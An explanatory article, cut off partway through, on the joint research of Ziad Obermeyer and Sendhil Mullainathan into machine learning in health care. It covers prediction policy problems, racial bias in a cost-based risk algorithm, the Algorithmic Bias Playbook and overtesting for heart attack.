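# The research partnership of Ziad Obermeyer and Sendhil Mullainathan on machine learning in health care

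## How did a physician and an economist come to work together, and on what idea?

Ziad Obermeyer, an emergency physician at the University of California, Berkeley, and Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), have worked together since the early 2010s on machine learning in health care. In machine learning, a program finds patterns in past cases and uses them to make predictions about new ones. Their joint papers cover racial bias in a widely used health algorithm, doctors' decisions to test for heart attack and, most recently, sudden cardiac death. They also co-founded two organisations that supply health data, the non-profit Nightingale Open Science and the company Dandelion Health. Most of this work is based on the idea that many medical decisions depend on a forecast, so a better forecast can improve the decision and show where doctors go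 wrong.

### Two careers

Obermeyer studied history and then took a master's degree in history and philosophy, with an interest in how scientific fields form. He worked briefly in management consulting before going to medical school and training in emergency medicine. He told MIT Sloan Management Review in 2023 that as a practising doctor he would lie awake after a shift, worrying about a patient he had sent home or a test he should have ordered, and that he turned much of this stress into research. He became an assistant professor at Harvard Medical School and won an Early Independence Award from the US National Institutes of Health, according to Harvard Medical School's *Ziad Obermeyer* profile. He later moved to Berkeley.

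Mullainathan was born in a village in Tamil Nadu, India, and moved to Los Angeles as a child. He studied mathematics, computer science and economics at Cornell and finished a doctorate in economics at Harvard in 1998, as Simison recounts in *The AI Economist* (2025). He became known for his work in behavioural economics, which uses psychology to study economic choices. In one well-known experiment, he and Marianne Bertrand answered job advertisements with fictitious CVs and found that White-sounding names drew 50 percent more callbacks than Black-sounding ones. He taught at MIT before joining Harvard in 2004 and the University of Chicago in 2018, according to HiCue Speakers' *Sendhil Mullainathan* profile. At Chicago's Booth School of Business, he was the first faculty director of the Center for Applied Artificial Intelligence. In 2024 he returned to MIT, where he holds a joint post in economics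 and computer science.

They met through Harvard, where Obermeyer had begun working with the health economist David Cutler and then with Cutler's colleague Mullainathan. Obermeyer says he began studying technical methods seriously at that time. Mullainathan had just finished *Scarcity*, a book with the psychologist Eldar Shafir, and was looking for a new subject. In 2012 he settled on machine learning because, as he told Simison, hardly anyone outside computer science was interested in it. Obermeyer came to the same methods through his clinical work. As he describes it, a diagnosis reduces test results, X-rays and a patient's appearance to the probability of a disease, and he came to think that doctors are most likely to make mistakes on problems that suit an algorithm.

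### How a model learns to predict

Suppose researchers want to predict which patients will die within a year. They collect the records of past patients, which include each patient's features (age, diagnoses, earlier treatments) and outcome. The outcome they train the model to predict is called the label. During training, the program searches for a rule that predicts the label from the features with as little error as possible. The rule then uses a new patient's features to produce a risk score, an estimate of how likely the outcome is or how large it will be.

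A flexible model can fit its training cases almost perfectly by picking up chance patterns in them, and then predict badly for other patients. Researchers call this overfitting. To guard against it, they set some patients aside before training and judge the model only on them. Athey (2019), in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, names the few substantive assumptions behind this procedure: the cases are independent of one another, and features and outcomes are related in the same way in the new cases as in the old ones. The second assumption can fail when a hospital uses a model built on another hospital's patients. A good test result also doesn't show whether the label was the right one to predict, a question that matters a great deal in the pair's later work.

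### The rain dance and the umbrella

Mullainathan and Obermeyer named their shared idea in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015), a paper they wrote with Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, and Jens Ludwig, an economist at Chicago. The paper opens with two people who care about rain. One faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance. The other sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella to work. Both could use a study of rain, but the first needs to know whether dancing causes it, while the second needs to know only how likely it is.

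The authors put the difference into an equation. Let X be the decision, Y the outcome (here, rain) and π the payoff, which depends on both. The effect of a small change in the decision is

dπ/dX = (∂π/∂X)(Y) + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X)

The first term on the right is the value of the action itself, with the outcome held fixed. It depends on Y, since an umbrella is useful only in the rain, so the decision-maker has to predict Y. The second term is the value the action gains by changing the outcome, which is how much the payoff rises with Y multiplied by how much the action changes Y. Estimating that change, ∂Y/∂X, requires causal knowledge. Umbrellas don't affect the weather, so their second term is zero and the decision requires only prediction. The first term is zero for a rain dance, which has no value apart from the rain it might bring. A prediction policy problem is a decision like the one about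 the umbrella, whose value depends on forecasting an outcome and not on knowing what causes it. Real decisions generally contain both terms, and the pure cases assume that one of them is zero.

Economists had mostly worked on the second term, and Kleinberg and colleagues argue that their usual tool, ordinary least squares regression, is poorly suited to the first. It chooses the coefficients that best fit the data in hand, and it is unbiased, meaning that its estimates would average out to the truth over many samples. Suppose it gives one variable a coefficient of 1, give or take 0.001, and another a coefficient of 4, give or take 10. The unbiased forecast uses the 4, but the true value could easily be −6 or 14, so the second variable mostly adds noise. The expected squared error of a forecast includes both the square of its bias and its variance, which is how much the forecast would change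 from one sample to the next. Least squares keeps the bias at zero however large the variance is. A forecaster would do better to shrink the second coefficient towards zero, which adds some bias but can reduce the total error by lowering the variance.

Machine-learning methods instead look for the function f that minimises

Σ(y − f(x))² + λR(f)

where the sum is the error on the training data and R(f) is a penalty on functions that make unstable predictions, for example linear ones with large coefficients. The number λ sets the price of instability, and at λ = 0 the method is ordinary regression again. The data can choose λ. Researchers split the training cases into parts, fit the model on all but one, see which λ predicts the remaining part best, and repeat. In exchange for better forecasts they give up the usual reading of the coefficients, which no longer say reliably how much each variable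 matters.

The statistician Andrew Gelman accepted the use of forecasts in decisions but objected to the credit given to machine learning. He pointed out that statisticians had been using data to set this kind of tuning number since the 1960s, and that he and his colleagues had combined such a model with a decision analysis, on radon in homes, nearly twenty years earlier. He also noted that the best weather forecasts draw on causal models of the atmosphere, so even someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella benefits from somebody's causal knowledge. His complaint about priority seems fair, and Kleinberg and colleagues partly concede it when they call machine learning an offshoot of older statistics. It doesn't undermine their point that economists had neglected a whole class of decisions.

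### Replacing hips and knees

Their worked example comes from Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people over 65. Each year about 500,000 of its members have a joint replaced, usually a hip or a knee, for roughly $15,000 each. Recovery is painful and can take many months, while the benefit builds up over years. For a patient who dies within the year, the operation brings pain and expense with almost no benefit. Judging whether it is worthwhile therefore requires predicting how long the patient will live.

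The researchers drew a 20 percent sample of 7.4 million Medicare members, of whom 98,090 had a hip or knee replaced in 2010. In the first month after surgery, 1.4 percent died. The researchers left those deaths out of the forecast because the surgery might have caused them. Another 4.2 percent died in the following eleven months, which is about the yearly death rate for Medicare as a whole, so on average the operations looked sensible. The researchers trained a model on 65,395 of the patients, using 3,305 variables from insurance claims filed before the operation, and ranked the other 32,695 by predicted risk of death.

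| Riskiest share of patients | Died 1–12 months after surgery | Futile operations avoided per year | Spending redirected per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43.5% | 1,984 | $30 million |
| 5% | 35.8% | 8,061 | $121 million |
| 10% | 24.2% | 10,512 | $158 million |
| 30% | 13.6% | 16,151 | $242 million |

Kleinberg and colleagues give the death rate of the riskiest 1 percent as 56 percent in their text but 43.5 percent in their table. The lower figure is probably right, because they also say this group accounts for a tenth of all the futile operations. With an average death rate of 4.2 percent, that would require about 42 percent of the group to have died.

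The two right-hand columns come from a simulation scaled up to all of Medicare. It reassigns the risky patients' operations to people who had not had surgery but appeared eligible because they had had repeated doctor's visits, physical therapy or joint injections for arthritis. The replacements start at the median predicted risk among those eligible. Each dollar figure is the number of futile operations avoided times about $15,000. Medicare's bill does not fall, because the money goes to other patients' surgery. A drawback is that reassigning the riskiest tenth of operations would postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived through the year.

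Kleinberg and colleagues also use the example to argue about why waste happens. Health economists usually blame moral hazard, the use of care worth less than it costs because the patient does not bear the cost or the provider is paid for it. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a surgeon who forecast well and simply wanted more business would operate on all the low-risk candidates before operating on people likely to die. Many low-risk candidates had not had the surgery, which points to bad forecasting as a second cause. Insurance claims do not show how many of them had been offered surgery and refused it, so the inference is suggestive at best. The idea that bad forecasting causes waste became the main theme of the heart-attack study.

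Susan Athey, an economist at Stanford, accepts that hardly anyone would replace the hip of a person almost certain to die soon. But she worries about making this a general rule, because the people most at risk are a different group from those who gain or lose most from an intervention. Finding the second group, she argues, is a causal question that calls for real or natural experiments. The table supports her argument, since more than half of even the riskiest 1 percent survived the year. Whether surgery was a mistake for them depends on how much relief it brought, which a mortality forecast doesn't measure. A footnote in the 2015 paper gives a partial answer. Visits for joint pain, therapy and injections did not differ much with predicted risk, so the riskiest patients did not seem to need the operation more than others, but this doesn't show how much the operation helped them.

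### How much spending is predictably futile?

Mullainathan and Obermeyer next worked with the economists Liran Einav of Stanford and Amy Finkelstein of MIT to apply the method to a much bigger claim about waste. About 5 percent of Medicare's members die in a given year, yet a quarter of its spending goes to people in their last twelve months. Commentators often cite this as evidence that money is wasted on hopeless cases. In *Predictive modeling of US healthcare spending in late life*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2018) objected that only spending on people who were sure to die could show such waste, and that these are a different group from the people who do die.

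They took 5.6 million members alive on 1 January 2008, used the previous year's claims to predict each one's chance of dying within the year, and examined the predictions for the third of the sample they had held back. Almost nobody was certain to die. At the 95th percentile of risk, the predicted chance of death was only about 25 percent, and fewer than a tenth of those who died had started the year with a predicted chance above 50 percent. People with predictions that high accounted for less than 5 percent of spending.

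In *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, slides for a microeconomics course at MIT, Autor (2025) explains the pattern with Bayes' rule and rounded figures. Of 1,000 members, about 10 have a predicted risk of death above one half, and about 5 of those die. The other 990 have a death rate of 4.5 percent, or about 45 deaths. So only about 5 of the 50 deaths are in the group whose members were more likely than not to die.

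Einav and colleagues tested whether a better model would change the result. They artificially improved their predictions by blending them with what actually happened, giving the true outcome a weight of one tenth. The blended predictions would rank a random person who died above a random survivor 96 percent of the time, better than any published model the researchers knew of. Even so, the people with a predicted risk above 47 percent accounted for just 5 percent of spending. Predicting at hospital admission, when doctors make many of the expensive choices, did not change the result either. Fewer than 4 percent of the admitted patients who died within a year had a predicted risk above 80 percent.

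Spending is concentrated on people who die partly because they are sick. Survivors who had been equally ill cost about twice as much as the average survivor, and adjusting for this removes 30 to 50 percent of the apparent concentration. The rest is harder to explain, because people who died cost more than survivors with the same predicted risk. Finkelstein told MIT News that she hoped people would stop treating end-of-life spending as an obvious problem.

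This narrows the 2015 argument without overturning it. A knee replacement provides its benefits over years, so a 40 percent chance of death within the year is a strong reason against it. That reasoning doesn't apply to treatment for a dangerous illness, because the danger is the reason for giving it. A risk score can therefore identify particular operations that are unlikely to be worthwhile, but it doesn't reveal a large pool of spending on people already known to be dying. Einav and colleagues concluded that researchers would have to measure how specific treatments affect survival and quality of life, so the causal term of the equation is needed after all.

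### Who does what

The best evidence of how they divided the work concerns access to the data for the heart-attack study. In *Health Data Platforms*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer recall that when they began, they were on the faculty of the same university, but only one of them could see the records, because on paper he was an employee of an affiliated hospital. They do not say which of them it was, but it must have been Obermeyer, who worked at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston while Mullainathan taught economics in Cambridge. Any analyst who helped them also had to become a hospital employee, and the hospital had to hold the grant money.

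After getting access, they had to find out where the hospital kept its data, then extract and clean it. The electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, existed only as PDF images, so the team wrote code to turn them back into numbers. They also had to decide which patients belonged in the study and what would count as a missed heart attack, which they write took both deep medical knowledge and careful applied economics. The project lasted more than eight years and was published in a journal in 2022, so it must have begun around 2013 or earlier. They blame much of the delay on the access rules and, in a footnote, some of the rest on themselves. This frustration led to Nightingale and Dandelion.

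In the study's working paper, *A Machine Learning Approach to Low-Value Health Care*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) state that they contributed equally. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) lists Obermeyer as project leader and Mullainathan as co-investigator on a National Institute on Aging grant that helped pay for the heart-attack work. These roles are weak evidence of who had which ideas. For the late-life study, all four authors say they took part in the design, analysis and writing.

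Author order helps even less. Economists usually list names alphabetically, which puts Mullainathan ahead of Obermeyer on the 2015 paper, the late-life paper and the heart-attack paper. In medical journals, the first author tends to be whoever led the work, and the last a senior colleague. Obermeyer is first and Mullainathan last of four on the 2019 racial-bias study. *Cardiac screening in the young for the detection of cardiovascular disease* (Tardo and Sharma, 2026) lists Obermeyer first and Mullainathan fourth of five in its reference to the 2026 *Nature* paper about sudden cardiac death. This is weak evidence that Obermeyer led the more medical projects.

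### The same work, told by each

They present their joint work in separate talks, and neither man keeps to his own discipline. In his 2021 talk *Human and Machine Intelligence in Medicine*, Mullainathan tells three stories from their research, on heart-attack tests, racial bias and knee pain, and draws lessons that are mostly about data. He argues that skill with algorithms has become common while good medical data remain scarce, and that when a system fails, it is usually because the data don't mean what its builders thought. His example is a Google model that seemed to detect disease in chest X-rays but had learned to spot the pen marks radiologists had left on them.

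Obermeyer's 2023 talk *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, billed as joint work with Mullainathan, also focuses on the heart-attack study. He starts as a clinician might, with wasted tests and missed diagnoses, and then asks what a heart attack is. He answers that for an algorithm this is a question about data, because it depends on which recorded variable the model predicts. He then turns to economics, discussing natural experiments, incentives that backfire, and two behavioural models of why doctors err.

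Many medical algorithms learn to reproduce a doctor's reading of an image. Obermeyer and Mullainathan both consider this a mistake, because a model trained on doctors' judgments will copy their errors. Mullainathan's slogan is "Prediction not Emulation", and Obermeyer wants algorithms to learn from nature instead of from humans.

In a 2025 NBER talk, *Where machine learning fits into health and economics*, Obermeyer told economists what computer scientists could learn from their field, including weighing a prediction's costs and benefits and checking it against natural experiments. He ended by urging the audience to learn some medicine, and compared the moment to the early days of behavioural economics. He had made the same comparison for MIT Sloan Management Review two years earlier, with doctors in the role psychologists once had.

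## What goes wrong when an algorithm learns from a stand-in for health?

Learning from nature instead of from doctors, as Obermeyer recommends, is difficult because hospital records mainly describe the care that people received, and show the state of a patient's body only where someone checked it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer raised this problem in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017), as hospitals were beginning to adopt machine learning widely. Other critics had asked whether the patterns that machine learning finds are causal and whether they last. Mullainathan and Obermeyer worried more about measurement, because health data measure both the outcome and the features used to predict it imperfectly.

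### How a stroke gets into the record

Their example is stroke. For a stroke to appear in the data, a patient has to have one and decide to seek care, and a doctor has to test for it and enter the diagnosis. A product of three probabilities expresses the problem:

P(recorded stroke) = P(stroke) × P(seeks care, given a stroke) × P(doctor finds and records it, given both)

A model trained on recorded strokes learns to predict the left-hand side of the equation. Any feature that raises one of the three terms on the right will look like a risk factor, even if it has nothing to do with blood vessels in the brain.

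Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained such a model on the records of emergency patients. Some of the strongest predictors made medical sense, such as an earlier stroke or a history of heart disease. Others were odd, including accidental injury, a benign breast lump, colon cancer screening and sinusitis. A breast lump or a blocked sinus usually enters the record because someone went to a doctor about it, so these features probably identify people who use a lot of health care. The researchers then changed the outcome from stroke to death, which is recorded whether or not the person sought care, and the odd features no longer stood out as signs of higher risk. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since a real risk factor for stroke might not raise the overall death rate much.

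If a hospital used the stroke model to decide whom to scan, frequent visitors would get high scores and more scans. Those scans would find more strokes among them, which would seem to confirm the model. People who avoid doctors would get low scores and fewer scans. The model would direct more care to patients who may already use too much of it, which is the moral hazard in the paper's title. It would also miss the same diagnoses that doctors missed.

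Later work suggests that the third term differs by race. In *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, the economists Philip and Ozkaya (2024) found that doctors in Florida hospitals missed strokes about twice as often in Black patients as in others, mostly because they tested Black patients less. They could count the missed strokes because later evidence can reveal a stroke that a doctor overlooked. A model trained only on the initial diagnosis would underestimate Black patients' risk.

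### An algorithm that ranked patients by cost

The pair's best-known study found a similar fault in a commercial product. US hospitals and insurers run care-management programmes that offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. Places are expensive, so the organisations use software to choose patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. Their makers usually keep the details secret, but Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, drew on one widely used algorithm's inputs, label and scores, along with data on what later happened to the patients. Obermeyer and Mullainathan wrote the paper with Brian Powers of Brigham and Women's Hospital and Christine Vogeli of Massachusetts General Hospital.

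The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients between 2013 and 2015. All had insurance, mostly commercial. Each year the algorithm calculated a risk score from the previous year's insurance claims, with each patient's age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. For those above the 55th, it sent information to their doctors and asked the doctors to consider enrolling them.

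Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the same score, which would not have happened if the score measured need. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3 percent. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol. Using earlier trials and long-term studies, the researchers calculated that the gap in blood pressure alone implied a 7.6 percent difference in death rates, and the gap in blood sugar a 30 percent difference.

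The bias arose because the developer had trained the algorithm to predict a patient's total medical costs in the coming year, using costs as a proxy label for health needs. The algorithm predicted costs well for both Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Checking the predictions only against costs would have shown little sign of bias. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so accurate predictions of their costs understated how sick they were.

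Suppose Ann and Beth each have four chronic conditions. Ann lives near her clinic and sees her specialists regularly, and her care costs $3,000 a year per condition, or $12,000 in all. Beth loses a day's pay whenever she sees a doctor, so she skips appointments, and her care costs $2,000 per condition, or $8,000. A model can learn both patterns from the previous year's claims and forecast both bills correctly. If the programme admits everyone with a forecast of at least $12,000, Ann gets a nurse and Beth does not. Beth would need six conditions to get Ann's score. If Black patients are more often in Beth's position, those who reach a given score will be sicker than the White patients who reach it, even if the model has no data on race.

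Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine why Black patients cost less. Transport, work and childcare can keep poorer people from using care even when they have insurance. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently, and some patients distrust the health system. In an experiment the researchers cite, Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to White doctors. Black patients also had lower costs for specialists and planned hospital surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which suggests that some of them got care late.

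### How much would change?

To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th-percentile cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. This famous figure is probably higher than a hospital could achieve in practice, because the simulation uses the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a hospital could not know in advance.

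In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models, each on a different label, using two-thirds of the data for training and the rest for testing. One model predicted total costs, another predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model scored highest.

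| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own label, but none does badly on the others. The models differ most in which patients they select. Training on chronic conditions instead of costs nearly doubles the Black share of the selected group and reduces the share of total costs that the group accounts for by about a quarter. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have had little reason to worry about the choice of label.

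Doctors had a say in who joined the programme, so they could have compensated for errors in the scores. Among the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 percent, a difference that was not statistically significant in the researchers' test. Selecting the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have produced 26.9 percent. *Understanding Algorithmic Discrimination in Health Economics Through the Lens of Measurement Errors* distinguishes discrimination in the scores from discrimination by the people who act on them. In this hospital, most of the problem seems to have come from the scores, and the doctors did little to undo it.

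After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's inputs and training method but replaced its label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84 percent. This figure measures the change in the illness gap at a given score, not the change in enrolment. The new label was an experiment, and the paper reports only a plan to include such changes in a future version of the product.

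Predicting cost was a defensible choice if the programme was meant to save money, which Obermeyer and colleagues accept was part of its purpose. But they argue that care management saves money by preventing sudden crises that put people in hospital, while raising spending on primary care and help at home. Even a hospital that cared only about its budget would therefore do better to predict avoidable costs, which selects about 50% more Black patients than predicting total costs. Their argument still assumes that the sickest patients gain most from extra help, the kind of assumption Athey had questioned for hip replacements. The study measured who was ill but did not estimate how much the programme helped them.

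### Training on patients' pain

Doctors' judgments can also serve as a proxy label, but the model may then copy their errors. Obermeyer's example is diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease for which researchers trained a model on doctors' readings of eye images.

The pair examined this problem in knee osteoarthritis, a disease that wears down the joint. Radiologists grade its severity from X-rays, but Black patients report more pain than White patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the grading system might miss something inside it. Emma Pierson, David Cutler, Jure Leskovec, Mullainathan and Obermeyer tested the second possibility in *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021). They trained a neural network, a type of model well suited to images, to predict how much pain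 patients reported in each knee.

The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a long-running study of people aged 45 to 79 who had the disease or were at high risk of it. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes how the team trained the network on 2,877 people and tested it on another 1,295. They measured the average difference in pain between racial groups and checked how much of it remained among patients with equally severe disease. The gap shrank by 9 percent when they measured severity with the radiologists' grades and by 43 percent when they used the network's predictions.

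The network's only input was the X-rays, so it must have found something in them that the grades leave out. That could be joint damage, which would matter because doctors use severity when deciding who gets a new knee. It could also be a feature that is more common in one group but doesn't cause pain, and a statistical association can't fully distinguish the two. Either way, more than half of the gap remained unexplained. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* describes the study as a new kind of project because its algorithm was built to reduce a disparity, whereas most earlier research on fairness had looked for harm in algorithms already in use.

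### Predicting A while hoping for B

In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021), Mullainathan and Obermeyer generalise from these cases. They argue that algorithms trained on a badly measured proxy can reproduce and spread racial bias, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others. The title adapts that of a well-known management essay by Steven Kerr about organisations that reward one thing while hoping for another.

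The pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from the light that the skin absorbs, has a different kind of bias. It measures the right quantity but is less accurate for Black patients, probably because its makers calibrated it mainly on White people. Anyone who compares its readings with blood samples from both groups can find the fault. A cost-prediction algorithm passes the equivalent test because its forecasts match the costs of both groups. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* that no automated check will reveal a bad label. Somebody has to state what the algorithm should predict and compare its scores with that quantity.

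They found the same mismatch in many other tools. Clinics predict which patients will miss appointments so they can schedule around them, but the records don't separate people who chose not to come from people who had no way to get there. Models that predict new cases of heart or kidney failure usually learn from billing codes, which depend partly on the doctor, the hospital and the insurer. Outside medicine, tools use arrests as a stand-in for crime and income as a stand-in for creditworthiness.

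Removing race from the inputs doesn't solve the problem, since the cost algorithm didn't use race and was still biased. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues suggest that an algorithm with the right label may do better with race included, if race improves the prediction. That advice depends heavily on the label being right, because including race with a biased label would make the model reproduce the bias more precisely.

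### Is a better label enough?

*Science* published the 2019 study alongside *Assessing risk, automating racism* (2019), a commentary by Ruha Benjamin, a professor of African American studies at Princeton. Benjamin praises the researchers for identifying the mechanism but objects to their explanation that something about Black patients' interactions with the health system leads to less care. She replies that the cause is racism, and that Black patients "do not 'cost less,' so much as they are valued less". She also says that talk of patients' lack of trust shifts attention from whether medicine has earned it. She argues that the original algorithm might have worked for everyone if hospitals and doctors valued Black patients equally. She wants tools that measure how institutions produce risk, so that the public can hold them to account. She later told science writers that technology can be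 improved but is not the ultimate solution to structural racism, according to CASW's *Racism is no glitch, Benjamin tells science writers*.

She is right that a new label can achieve only so much. Changing it gives more Black patients access to a programme that enrolled about 1 percent of the hospital's patients in a year, but it doesn't change the $1,801 gap in spending. The label still matters while that gap exists, because a score based on cost gives the least extra help to people who already get too little care. The hospital can also change the score much sooner than the reasons for the gap. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody treats the new label as a cure for unequal care.

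A second objection is that the replacement labels are also flawed. A chronic condition counts as active only if a doctor has diagnosed it, so it depends on access to care just as a recorded stroke does. Even blood pressure readings are missing for people who never come in. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues admit this, and recommend checking an algorithm against several measures with different weaknesses. The flaw probably led the 2019 study to understate the racial gap in health, because doctors may miss more illness in Black patients. If so, a model trained on diagnoses would correct only part of the gap.

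*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) proposes a statistical remedy. The researcher builds a second model of how the proxy relates to the true outcome and uses it to predict the true outcome, instead of treating the proxy as the truth. Estimating that relationship requires either better measurements on some of the patients or assumptions. The method makes those assumptions explicit, but it can't replace the missing measurements.

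### The Center for Applied AI

The center Mullainathan directed at Chicago Booth opened in 2019. After the *Science* paper, the center set up the Algorithmic Bias Initiative to help other organisations find similar problems. UChicago News announced the initiative in *New UChicago initiative aims to improve health care algorithms for underrepresented groups*. The researchers worked with dozens of health-care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators, and published their method as a playbook in June 2021.

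The Algorithmic Bias Playbook has four steps. An organisation first lists every algorithm it uses, including simple scoring rules, and puts a senior person in charge of the list. It then writes down what each algorithm should predict and what it actually predicts, and compares the health of patients from different groups who have the same score. If it finds bias, it retrains the algorithm on a better label or stops using it. Finally, it sets up regular audits, keeps written records of each algorithm and gives staff a way to report concerns.

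One of the playbook's cases shows how much medical judgment the second step can require. Nearly every US emergency department sorts arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index, which combines a nurse's judgment with a guess at how many resources the patient will use. A large academic hospital suspected that resource use was a biased proxy for urgency. Emergency doctors and nurses listed the dangerous conditions they would not want to miss, and the team translated the list into diagnoses and test results it could find in the records. The index caught these conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients. The team paid most attention to patients the index missed, because briefly examining someone who turns out to be well does little harm.

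Another partner wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to people with high blood sugar. A model trained on all its patients would have treated those without a test as healthy. The team instead trained its model only on people who had been tested, then used it to score everyone. The partner planned to send home testing kits to the untested people with the highest scores. Early results disproportionately flagged patients of colour and people in poorer neighbourhoods. This approach assumes that tested and untested patients with similar records have similar blood sugar, which the kits would check.

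These cases are the team's own accounts, and the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* gives few figures for them, so they are weaker evidence than the 2019 study. Chicago Booth's website offers the playbook to executives, technical teams and regulators. The team called it a living document and promised to update it, but Mullainathan has since left Booth, and the edition on its website is still the one from June 2021.

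## Do doctors test the wrong patients for heart attack?

Doctors in emergency departments choose whom to test based partly on things that never enter the record. Researchers who study these departments therefore can't assume that tested and untested patients with similar records are alike, as the team behind the blood-sugar model could. This problem was central to the pair's longest joint project. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) used machine learning to examine how doctors test for heart attacks, and concluded that doctors test many patients who don't need it and fail to test others who do.

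A heart attack usually comes from a sudden blockage in an artery that supplies the heart. Doctors can open the artery with a stent, a small mesh tube, or route blood around the blockage in open-heart surgery. They first have to find the blockage, but its symptoms, such as chest pain and shortness of breath, also have many harmless causes. A stress test shows how the heart responds to exertion. In catheterisation, a more invasive test, a cardiologist threads a thin tube into the arteries.

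A test is worth its cost and risk only if a blockage is likely enough, so the doctor has to forecast the result before ordering it. This makes testing a prediction policy problem. In a simplified version of the study's model, the doctor orders a test when

h(X, Z) > t

where X is the information in the patient's record, Z is what only the doctor can see, h is the doctor's estimate of the risk, and t is the risk at which testing seems worthwhile. Moral hazard lowers t, for example because insurers pay the hospital for each test. A doctor with a low t and accurate estimates would order too many tests but would still test everyone at high risk. If high-risk patients who could benefit go without a test, h must be too low for them. Finding both overtesting (tests on people whose predictable risk is too low to justify them) and undertesting (no test for people whose risk is high enough) would therefore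 point to bad forecasts.

### Training a model on the tested patients

The records came from a large urban teaching hospital and covered 246,265 emergency visits by 129,859 patients between January 2010 and May 2015. Mullainathan and Obermeyer left out people aged 80 or over and those with conditions such as advanced cancer or dementia, who might not benefit from treatment. They kept people with apparently unrelated complaints, such as a sprained ankle, because blockages can cause unexpected symptoms. Doctors did a stress test or catheterisation within ten days of 2.9 percent of visits.

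The researchers trained their model on three-quarters of the patients and evaluated it on the rest. The inputs were 16,405 features available when the patient arrived, including two years of diagnoses, procedures, laboratory results and vital signs, and the main symptom noted at the triage desk. The label was whether a tested patient received a stent or open-heart surgery within ten days, which happened after 14.6 percent of tests. This label is a proxy, because it records how doctors treated an artery rather than the artery's actual state. Any unnecessary stents would make tests look more useful than they were and overtesting harder to detect, so they can't explain why the researchers found so much overtesting.

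### How a good average hides bad tests

The researchers next estimated what the tests cost per year of life added. Based on clinical trials, they assumed that prompt treatment reduces the harm from a blockage by a quarter, and they used each patient's age and chronic illnesses to estimate how many years that would save. On average, the tests cost $89,714 per life-year, well below the $150,000 that health economists commonly use as a limit, so the average alone would suggest that the hospital was testing sensibly.

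The table divides the tested patients into five equal groups by predicted risk. The last column covers all visits at the same level of risk, whether or not the patient was tested.

| Predicted risk | Tests that led to treatment | Cost per life-year | Visits that led to a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
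| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest fifth | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |
| All | 14.6% | $89,714 | 2.9% |

The average divides the total cost by the total life-years gained, and most of the gain comes from the riskiest patients. When the researchers sorted the tests by predicted risk, the highest fifth accounted for about 60 percent of the treated blockages, and the two lowest fifths together for less than 7 percent. Of all the tests, 62.4 percent exceeded the $150,000 limit, and as a group these cost $265,114 per life-year. Even under the researchers' most favourable assumptions about treatment, the three lowest-risk groups stay above $150,000. The calculation leaves out the reassurance of a negative result, but reassurance would have to be extremely valuable to justify $1.35 million per life-year.

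### Judging disagreements by what happened next

The table also shows that doctors tested only 38.3 percent of the patients in the highest-risk group. This means that the doctors and the model disagreed, but it isn't enough to show undertesting, because the model had only what was known on arrival, while a doctor can examine the patient and read an ECG taken minutes earlier. An examination might reveal a bruise that explains the patient's chest pain, an example Baicker and Obermeyer give in their 2022 commentary, *Overuse and Underuse of Health Care*.

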